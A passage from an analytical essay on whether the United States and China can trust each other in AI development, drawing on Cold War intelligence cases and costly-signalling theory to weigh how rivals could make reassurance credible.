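An American official who thinks there is a 30% chance that China seeks dominance should therefore distrust China, even while believing that it is probably just frightened. Lowering that estimate below 10% would take evidence almost four times as likely to come from a frightened state as from an aggressive one. A Chinese official with the same beliefs about the United States should reason the same way, and the two governments would then race even though neither had made an error.

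The answer changes if a race could end with both sides losing control of AI. Suppose such a disaster would be a loss of 100 on the scale where L1 was 1 and L2 was 9, and a needless race makes it five percentage points more likely. That adds 5 to L1. The effect on L2 is less clear, because an aggressive rival will race anyway. L2 shrinks if joining the race adds to the danger by making everyone cut more corners, but it grows if joining reduces the danger because the government's own developers are more careful and would win.

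| Assumption about losing control | L1 | L2 | Distrust pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such risk | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A needless race adds 5 points of risk | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Also, joining an aggressor's race adds 3 points | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Instead, joining an aggressor's race removes 3 points | 6 | 12 | 33% |

The official at 30% should now hold back in every row that includes the shared risk. In the earlier example, three ordinary data centers raised such an observer's belief to 38%, still below the second row's 40% threshold, but one buried site raised it to 63%.

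Someone who thinks that living under a rival's domination would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI will not be persuaded. If L2 is 99, distrust is the better choice when the chance that the rival is aggressive exceeds 1% without the shared risk, or about 6% with it. Two officials can agree about China's motives and the dangers of AI but disagree about whether to race, because one thinks defeat would be much worse than the other does. Anything that makes misplaced trust easier to recover from, such as the ability to catch up quickly, lowers L2 and lets a government trust its rival at a higher risk of being wrong.

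Governments still have to estimate *p*, and the Cold War offers some cases in which later evidence showed who had estimated well.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized mass production of the missiles.

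At the end of the 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, in a declassified estimate published by the State Department (*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*). They cut this forecast sharply in September 1961 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*). According to a later estimate, also published by the State Department, the Soviets deployed their first type of ICBM on four launchers outside the test range.

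| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | 140–200 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |
| First-generation launchers deployed outside the test range | 4 |

US intelligence agencies had so little direct evidence about Soviet missiles that they based the first forecast partly on calculations of how many Soviet planners would need for various purposes. The Air Force's intelligence chief assumed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 350 to 450. A number derived from an assumed motive can't be evidence of that motive. An American who estimates China's hidden compute by asking how much China would need to win a race would make the same mistake.

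Khrushchev's boasts misled Americans too. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes him explaining to his son that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power." The Soviet Union had only two ICBMs deployed at the end of 1960, and the United States had at least as many throughout the supposed gap. Until January 1960, the Pentagon had also been giving Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, rather than what it probably would build. The Air Force, whose forecasts were the highest, stood to gain most from a larger missile budget.

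The most useful evidence came from flight tests, photographs and a spy. Most of the agencies noticed the "deliberate and orderly" pace of Soviet missile tests and correctly concluded that there was no crash program, though their forecasts were still far too high. In August 1960 the first fully successful photographic satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, who was spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The analysts had difficulty because they had to prove a negative, which required pictures of every place missiles might be.

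The low number did not show that Soviet aims were modest. In September 1961 the agencies attributed it to the missile itself, which was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and they still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. By mid-1964 they counted more than 200. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that forecasts in the 1960s then tended to be too low. The Soviets also already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so an American who decided in 1961 that the whole Soviet threat was imaginary would have been wrong as well.

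### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The missile gap was a false alarm, but American hawks were right in the 1980s that a Soviet radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited defenses against missiles and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they would be easy to tell apart from radars that guide interceptors toward incoming warheads. The Soviet Union built the radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 600 miles inside its border, according to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*.

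Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. An American official answered that it was the wrong kind of radar in the wrong place. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* warned that Moscow could add interceptors later, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), hardliners saw the radar as evidence that the Kremlin wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war.

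The radar did violate the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, acknowledged this in an internal memo in December 1986. Hoffman (2010) published the memo with other Soviet documents in *The Glasnost tours*. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to parliament and described the station as "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

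The hardliners were wrong about why Moscow had built the radar. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the Soviet government approved it in 1979 to close a gap in its warning of missiles from the northeast. A legal site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure. Two former Soviet arms control experts quoted by Arms Control Wonk recalled that cost decided the choice of site. The CIA had worked out the radar's purpose and the reason for its location by June 1986, but did not declassify its report until 2000.

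The radar's position and direction were therefore excellent evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but poor evidence of why. The false cover story was also poor evidence of motive, since a government that was only trying to save money had told it. Podvig adds that the gap hardly mattered, because the only American missiles that could have exploited it were unsuited to a disarming first strike. Soviet leaders broke the treaty for a very small gain in safety, which a rival could easily mistake for greed. If inspectors found an undeclared Chinese data center after an AI agreement, they would know that China had cheated but would still have to find out why.

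### Soviet biological weapons

Observers who trusted Moscow on biological weapons were badly wrong. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover, and the whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

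In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against the American biological weapons program, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the organization's weapons work. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible for the outbreak. Meselson then led research showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

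This case fits the deterrence model best of the four, because one side gave up a weapon and the other secretly built more. But fear may have contributed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. Even if his colleagues believed the same, the danger to other countries was just as great. A rival may cheat out of fear as well as aggression, so a government has to consider that risk before relying on an agreement.

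The treaty signature and the civilian institutes misled people, and there were no missile silos to photograph. The unusual pattern of illness and insiders' testimony were much more informative. Research on AI algorithms is more like this program than like the Krasnoyarsk radar, because outsiders can't recognize it from the shape of a building.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO practiced its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet forces went on alert, and historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

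The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the fear was real. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting intelligence effort was called Operation RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Andropov was the Soviet leader by the time of the exercise. Eight days after it ended, his defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in Pravda that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. American forces had given him some cause for worry. That spring, Navy aircraft had made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island, and an official American history says such operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did."

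Miles (2020) replies in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Operation RYaN was nowhere near operational in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The National Security Archive agrees that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Andropov once told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong.

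The documents are good evidence that Soviet leaders worried about an American attack in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that this exercise brought them close to launching their own. Andropov's secret speeches deserve the most weight because he gave them to his own officers and had no reason to posture for foreigners. His remark about checkmate also resembles how many people now imagine a decisive strategic advantage in AI.

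Many of the signs that Moscow told KGB officers to watch for, such as blood bank supplies and the activities of church leaders, would have been very poor indicators of an attack. Others, such as activity at missile depots, were sensible. An officer ordered to report signs of war every two weeks will find some, and analysts who count data centers to prove that a race exists could have the same problem.

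American intelligence made the opposite error, concluding in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A presidential advisory board later gave more credence to reports of Soviet fears from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. In *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, Ambinder concludes from the board's report that the scare was real and that intelligence officials missed it. Less than a year before the exercise, Jervis had remarked that leaders rarely tried to reconstruct how their rivals saw the world, though one would expect every government to have an office for doing so.

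The Soviet alert was ambiguous. Signals intelligence showed that one Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021). Leonard Perroots, the American general who oversaw the exercise, decided not to raise his own forces' readiness in response. Soviet officers had orders to look for such an increase, and would have seen one if he had.

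### Where the models predict different conduct

In these cases, photographs and other physical evidence often showed what a state had built, but its reasons for building it emerged mainly from private papers and insiders. Outsiders have few such sources on AI policy in Beijing, and Chinese observers may not have many more on Washington. Both have to look instead for actions that would distinguish a frightened state from an ambitious one.

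| Situation | A mainly frightened state | A mainly dominance-seeking state |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival makes a concession | Relaxes or offers something in return | Takes the concession and demands more |
| Its rival applies pressure | Builds faster | Backs down if it believes the threat |
| Its rival slows down | Slows down too | Keeps building |
| Its rival becomes less threatening | Becomes less secretive | Stays secretive, especially near a breakthrough |
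| Its rival proposes mutual inspections | Accepts if they protect its secrets | Refuses, or excludes the sites that matter |
| It gains a lead | Accepts limits on both sides | Uses the lead to make demands |

The clearest recent concession is Washington's 2025 decision to let Nvidia resume selling some restricted chips to China. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy them fits neither prediction, but after Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese officials may not have regarded the sales as a concession. Chip sales are also a poor test of China's motives. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a state should avoid conceding resources that add to the other side's strength, because a state that can take more may start to want more. If China became more assertive after buying a million advanced chips, nobody could tell whether it already had those ambitions or developed them because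 of the sale.

There is a longer record of how China responds to pressure. Since the US imposed export controls in 2022, China has put more effort into making its own chips, and some of its companies appear to have used banned chips. The spiral model predicts this response, but an ambitious state that expected the controls to tighten whatever it did would have acted the same way, so the response is only slight evidence of fear.

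A country would learn more about its rival's motives by slowing its own AI development, because a frightened rival would be expected to slow down in response and an aggressive one would not. Neither country has slowed its AI development as a whole, so neither has seen how the other would respond. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's proposal does not show how it would respond to a slowdown alone, because the proposal also included tighter chip controls.

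Secrecy is a less reliable sign of a rival's motives than it seems. The Soviet Union hid both how few missiles it had under Khrushchev and how much work its biological weapons program, Biopreparat, was doing. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret, but companies that are behind have commercial reasons to give models away. A change in openness would be more informative than its present level. If China began to withhold its models just as American pressure eased, fear would be a less likely explanation, though its companies might have begun to profit from keeping their methods private.

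Refusing inspection can also be a sign of weakness. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites. According to Hoffman, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed in February 1987 that Moscow invite Americans to see the test site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, but the leadership refused after party staff objected that the visitors would realize how old the equipment was. When Americans finally visited in July 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers comparable to industrial ones on sale in the West and called the site "really pitiful." Allowing a visit also proves little. In September 1987 Soviet officials let members of Congress tour the Krasnoyarsk radar and take more than 1,000 photographs, two years before Moscow admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

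Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to open its AI sites to the other's inspectors. China already accepts chemical weapons inspections, but it has far less compute than the United States, so embarrassment may give it a reason to refuse AI inspections, as it did the officials at Sary Shagan. The United States has less to be embarrassed about but more secrets to lose. Offering inspections that protect both sides' methods would test a rival's intentions better than demanding full access, which even a peaceful government might reject.

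Only the United States has had a large overall lead in AI, and it has used that lead partly to restrict China. A Chinese observer can fairly treat this as evidence of aggression. But a frightened country with the same lead might also restrict its rival, and Washington's decision to allow H200 chip sales to China suggests that it does not always prioritize keeping its lead.

To lower an official's estimate that a rival is aggressive from 30% to below 10%, evidence would have to be about four times as likely to come from a frightened state as from an aggressive one. None of this evidence comes close. Three independent observations that were each 1.6 times as likely to come from a frightened state would together be enough.

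### Rivals that are both frightened and greedy

A state can be both frightened and ambitious, though the table treats these as alternatives. Glaser argues that Jervis's two models overlook some types of adversary, most importantly the insecure greedy state, which wants more than safety and is also afraid. Threats can make such a state more dangerous by frightening it, and concessions by feeding its ambition. In Foreign Affairs, he writes that the usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's military advantages and weaken it economically, but that the choice is harder when the state is insecure. The safest response would be a defense that denies a greedy state its gains without endangering it, but this is hard to build with AI because the same chips serve both defense and offense.

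Evidence that a rival is frightened is therefore a weaker guide to its ambitions than people often assume. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China is only frightened, a 10% chance that it is only greedy, a 20% chance that it is both and a 20% chance that it is neither. The total chance that it is greedy is then 30%. If the analyst reads a secret speech proving that Chinese leaders are frightened, that chance falls only to 20/70, or 29%. An analyst who believed that China could not be both frightened and greedy would have lowered it to zero. In the same way, Andropov's fear of a nuclear attack did not show that the Soviet Union had no ambitions. Qi's account of the American and Chinese armed forces describes rivals that are both frightened and greedy.

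Some aggressors also do not see themselves as aggressors. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give the example of states like Kaiser Wilhelm's Germany, which forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. The notes suggest that conciliation may be safer with such states. A state that knows its demand is illegitimate will take a concession as a sign of weakness, while a state that believes in its claim may think it has only received its due. Chinese leaders regard their claim to Taiwan as legitimate, and American leaders tend to regard their country's technological lead in the same way. Each country could therefore pursue aims that alarm the other while sincerely seeing itself as defensive.

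A government may also contain people with different aims. Velikhov wanted to open Soviet sites while party officials wanted to keep them closed, and Katayev privately conceded the Krasnoyarsk radar violation while his government denied it. In November 1987 five senior officials, including Shevardnadze, still recommended trading the radar for American concessions. Americans who asked what the Soviet Union wanted would have heard different answers from different officials. Chinese ministries also differed in public over Amodei's essay, at least in tone.

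When factions disagree, a rival's policy can affect which of them wins. In October 1987 Gorbachev offered to stop work on the radar for a year, and Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States would accept only its dismantling. Shultz eventually succeeded, but he was dealing with a leader who wanted an arms treaty and had a physicist arguing for openness. The same demand might have failed with Andropov, whose officials could have presented it as further proof that the Americans were preparing to attack.

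## What makes reassurance believable

A frightened state can try to show that it is frightened by doing something an ambitious state would not do. But an ambitious state also gains from seeming frightened, so it will copy any gesture that requires little enough sacrifice.

### What a costly signal reveals

Andrew Kydd showed in 1997 how rational states could come to distrust each other. In 2000 he set out a theory of how they could regain trust, which he developed in a 2005 book. The theory relies on costly signals, which are statements or acts that are informative because their drawbacks would deter a state with other motives from imitating them. A signal reassures a rival only if a state seeking security would send it and a state seeking dominance would not.

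Suppose a state wants its rival to hold back in a race. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to a security-seeking state. A dominance-seeking state would only pretend to hold back, and deceiving the rival is worth 6 to it. The table shows what each state would do, depending on how much it must give up to send a signal the rival would trust.

| Cost of the signal | Security-seeking state | Dominance-seeking state | What the rival learns |
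|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pays, and gains 6 overall | Pays, and gains 2 overall | Nothing |
| 8 | Pays, and gains 2 overall | Refuses, since it would lose 2 | The state's type |
| 12 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

Only a cost between 6 and 10 separates the two types. Kydd's central, more general result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The cost is often such a risk. For example, a state that withdraws tanks from a border will regret it if its neighbor attacks.

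Real signals rarely separate states so neatly, because governments of the same type value cooperation differently. If 80% of security-seeking governments and 20% of dominance-seeking ones would send a signal, the likelihood ratio is 4, just enough to bring the official who started at 30% below the 10% threshold for trust.

AI could make this kind of signal useless. Suppose a dominance-seeking state expects AI to give it control over its rivals, so that deceiving them is worth 20 to it, while a security-seeking state values their trust at 10. Both would make an up-front sacrifice smaller than 10, but only the dominance-seeking state would make one between 10 and 20, so a sacrifice that large would be a reason for suspicion.

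A penalty that falls only on cheaters can still make a promise believable. If the penalty exceeds 20, a dominance-seeking state has no reason to break its promise, and a security-seeking state never incurs the penalty because it keeps its word. Both types can make the promise, so the rival learns nothing about their motives, but it can rely on the promise.

### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more. It classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek's examples are about threats, so the table adds a comparable reassurance for each.

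| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example of a threat | Comparable reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public threat that would embarrass a leader who backed down | A public pledge not to invade |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Destroying weapons |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining nuclear weapons at a base in an ally's country | Paying for inspectors over many years |
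| Reducible | At once, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | A deposit that a third party returns if the state keeps its promise |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Building a nuclear base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost, which Quek very roughly estimates at $260 million a year for a NATO base. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was a reducible cost, because it was disruptive at the time but would have made a war less costly.

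Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read that one country had threatened another with war over territory. Each person learned that the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
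|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the cost was reducible, and part of that improvement may come from the wording. With no cost attached, the threat was the same in every version, but its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on which kind of cost the version described. The reducible-cost version started with the lowest rating and rose to about the same level as tying hands.

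Officials seem to respond to costly signals too. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a state's resolve. This finding may not apply to reassurance, which depends on believing that a state will not fight. If it does, a government that makes a token concession may gain nothing from it.

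### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest apply this theory to a United States that might gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. They ask how it could convince rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival, so that those rivals would not attack first. Their advice would limit how the United States uses its advantage, not how fast it develops AI. Beijing would therefore have to predict how Washington would use a power it does not yet have.

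American reassurance faces what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, which is that a signal the United States sends now has to bind a much stronger United States later. The country's present conduct shows only how it behaves while others can resist, and a sum of money that looks enormous today might be trivial once AI has greatly enlarged the economy.

A second obstacle is the type-shift problem. Signaling models usually assume that a state's motives stay fixed, but they may change when new leaders take office or current leaders gain great power. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* gives two examples. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck built a reputation for restraint that delayed an alliance between France and Russia for decades, but his successors undermined that reputation. In 2003, the Libyan leader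 Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear program after receiving assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. Eight years later, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against him.

Sunk costs fail to make reassurance believable when a decisive advantage is at stake, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to the United States whatever its motives, and an aggressive United States would gain another 20 by dominating its rivals. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to 10 to be trusted and an aggressive one up to 30, so any cost high enough to deter the aggressive one would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the sender bears them however it uses its advantage.

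Tying hands is better in principle because it penalizes only a state that cheats, but the penalty has to exceed everything an aggressor could gain. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties are that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if their country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a country that dominated them.

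A deposit held by a third party would not depend on voters or foreign governments, and Patell and Guest consider reducible costs like this among the more promising signals. But a deposit large enough to deter an aggressor might be politically impossible, and a dominant United States might take it back by force. The holder could try to prevent this by destroying the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack.

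In Patell and Guest's formal model, too, a large enough penalty on cheaters constrains both types without revealing which is which. The two types behave differently only if the aggressive one would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use.

Foreclosure guarantees go further by making it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later. For example, it could build only AI that lacks the necessary abilities or would refuse to help. A rival certain of such a guarantee would not need to know anything about American motives.

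Such certainty is a long way off. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to confirm that every system they knew about was safe and that no others existed. Ordinary research could still produce new weapons. Each AI system would also have to pass its limits on to any successor it helped build. Patell and Guest add that a technique for permanently locking in an AI's behavior could also lock in bad principles.

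### Why uncertainty makes the task easier

A rival would be hardest to reassure if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest think real rivals would have doubts. They might not know whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, or whether the United States would use it to destroy them. They might also expect to catch up, in which case a US promise of restraint would need to hold for only a few years.

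In Patell and Guest's model, a rival should not attack if the chance of American aggression is at most the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate up to a 20% chance of aggression. A rival certain of an American advantage would therefore need to be at least 80% sure that the United States would not misuse it.

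Now suppose the rival sees a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so. The chance that the United States gets the advantage is then 24%. Even if the rival thought the United States was 80% likely to misuse it, the overall chance of misuse would be about 19%, and the rival should not attack.

This is less encouraging for preventing a race as well as a war, because a rival loses much less by building faster than by fighting. If the rival would lose only 2 by racing, and racing would save it from domination, it would race whenever the danger was above 2%. With the same doubts about whether the United States could gain an advantage, it would need to be about 92% sure that the United States would not misuse one in order to hold back. China could therefore believe a US promise not to misuse an advantage enough to refrain from attacking,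 and still have good reason to race.

Some Americans may see any such promise as a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit by avoiding a war that would be extremely damaging even if it won. They point out that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. But they acknowledge that once a country can bind itself in this way, adversaries may press it for less reasonable promises.

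### Reassurance in steps

A state that cannot make one convincing gesture could try a series of smaller ones. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a limited concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choosing. The first side keeps making concessions for a while even without a response, and makes larger ones if the other side reciprocates.

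Osgood wanted the other side to be able to check each step, and he insisted that the state making concessions keep its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout. If the other side exploited a concession, the state would respond firmly, but only enough to restore the previous position.

Small losses can together deter deception. In the first example, a dominance-seeking state would gain 6 from deception, so it would not start a series of seven steps that would each lose it 1. But it would start if it expected to win the rival's trust after three. After six, it would take the seventh as well, because it could not recover its earlier losses. A rival that plans to demand many steps may therefore learn more if it says so at the beginning.

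#### Kennedy in 1963

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks on a test ban would begin in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the authorities stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that the Soviet Union was halting production of strategic bombers. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

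Neither side gave up much. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous year, and the Soviet Union was coming to rely more on missiles than on bombers. Relations improved quickly, but American beliefs about Soviet motives changed much less. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, supported the treaty only with safeguards, including a strong program of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric ones.

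The speech's own effect is also hard to judge, because the missile crisis had frightened both governments and they might have reached a test ban anyway. Kennedy's assassination that November ended the experiment before anyone could see whether larger steps would follow.

#### Gorbachev in 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up far more, and American officials still took years to believe him. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed tests in early 1987. That December, Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles under which his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and admitted American inspectors.

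On December 7, 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years without waiting for the West to do the same. It would also give up 10,000 tanks in Europe, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Units equipped for assault river crossings would leave those countries too. An army needs such units mainly to advance, so withdrawing them revealed more about Soviet plans than cutting the same number of border guards would have.

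NATO governments welcomed Gorbachev's speech, but the administration of George H. W. Bush, which took office in January 1989, began with a long policy review. That month Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, warned that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. This caution was reasonable, because the Soviet Union and its allies would still have more tanks than NATO after the cuts, and a Soviet Union that only wanted time to repair its economy before resuming the contest would also have cut its army.

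A state with that plan would have been much less likely to let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, as Gorbachev did later in 1989. By the time he met Bush at Malta that December, more than four years after suspending nuclear tests, American leaders had largely accepted that he was sincere.

Kydd uses his theory to explain Gorbachev's success, and Forsberg (1999) also argues in *Power, interests and trust* that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. But Gorbachev badly needed to save money, and Reagan's trust in him owed much to their personal meetings. Neither Washington nor Beijing is under comparable pressure to cut its AI program, so both are less likely to make concessions as large as his.

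### Whether people believe assurances

Experiments suggest that a state's record has a limited effect on whether people believe its promises. In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan, and promises peaceful relations in return. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands, and others read that it had later demanded more. The researchers also varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region.

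A record of restraint raised belief in China's assurance by about 0.34 points on a five-point scale and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. It did not make China's threats less credible. Chinese superiority made the threats more credible but lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.2 points. Even respondents who read about this record thought, on average, that China was about as likely as not to challenge the United States again after getting the islands.

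The respondents who read about a bad record had learned both that China broke its word and that it bullied a neighbor, and either could have made them suspicious. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) separated the two in a survey of 1,515 Americans. All read about a massive military buildup by either China or Japan, but only some read that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment to peace.

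This information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but belief in Japan's by only 0.16. Americans may have attributed a broken promise to the country's character when it was a rival and to its circumstances when it was an ally. However, respondents were no less willing to work with either government on other matters. Takei also leaves open whether the prospect of losing credibility makes a state's promises more believable.

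If the results of these two studies hold for AI, the American lead in compute makes American assurances harder to believe, and Chinese assurances will become harder to believe as China catches up. Washington's repeated changes to its chip rules may also make Chinese officials doubt its promises. But both studies surveyed only Americans, and neither shows how Chinese officials would judge an American promise.

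### Gestures that leave the sender exposed

The political scientist Evan Braden Montgomery argued in 2006 that a military concession large enough to reveal a state's motives will usually leave it vulnerable if its rival turns out to be aggressive. Smaller, safer concessions prove little. Frightened states are the least willing to take the risk of a large concession, so the states that most need to reassure each other may be unable to.

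In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes describe the opposing view that a peaceful state can always find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be credible but is not too dangerous to send, even when distrust is high. A simple model shows how this could work. Let *q* be the probability that the rival returns a concession, and *v* the state's loss if the rival takes advantage of it instead. With the values from the first example, a security-seeking state should make the concession if 10*q* > *v*(1 − *q*), and a dominance-seeking state should make it if 6*q* > *v*(1 − *q*).

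| Chance that the rival reciprocates | Largest loss a dominance-seeking state would risk | Largest loss a security-seeking state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 40 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A concession separates the types if the amount it puts at risk falls between the two figures in a row of the table. When trust is low, the concession has to be small, but it can still be informative because a dominance-seeking state would not risk even that much.

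This reply assumes that the rival knows how much danger the sender believed it faced. A rival that considers itself harmless will see little courage in a small concession, and small costs added little credibility in most of Quek's experiments. The reply also fails if deception is worth 20, because a dominance-seeking state would then take twice as much risk as a security-seeking one at every level of trust.

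A state can also give up its means of attack and keep its means of defense, as Gorbachev did with his river-crossing units. This is much harder with compute, which serves both purposes. Alternatively, the side with the larger margin of safety could move first. Because it leads in compute, the United States could make a larger concession than China could at the same risk.

Kennedy and Gorbachev could both risk their concessions because their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack if the other side proved hostile. Osgood made keeping this deterrent a condition of his plan. Leaders who believe AI could overcome their nuclear deterrent could not count on that protection and would have good reason to make smaller concessions than either man did.

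## Signals that could separate AI restraint from concealed racing

A government that says it is building AI more slowly than it could may be telling the truth, or it may be engaged in concealed racing, professing restraint while secretly continuing to develop capabilities. Small concessions are easier to fake than large ones. Its rival can judge each measure by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a restrained state is to take that measure than a state racing in secret.

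Suppose the rival initially sees a 50% chance that the other side is showing restraint. A signal with a ratio of 1 leaves that estimate unchanged, a ratio of 2 raises it to 67%, and a ratio of 9 raises it to 90%, about the level that the harsher version of the stag hunt required. Most steps that governments and companies could take now have ratios well below 9.

### Pledges and published rules

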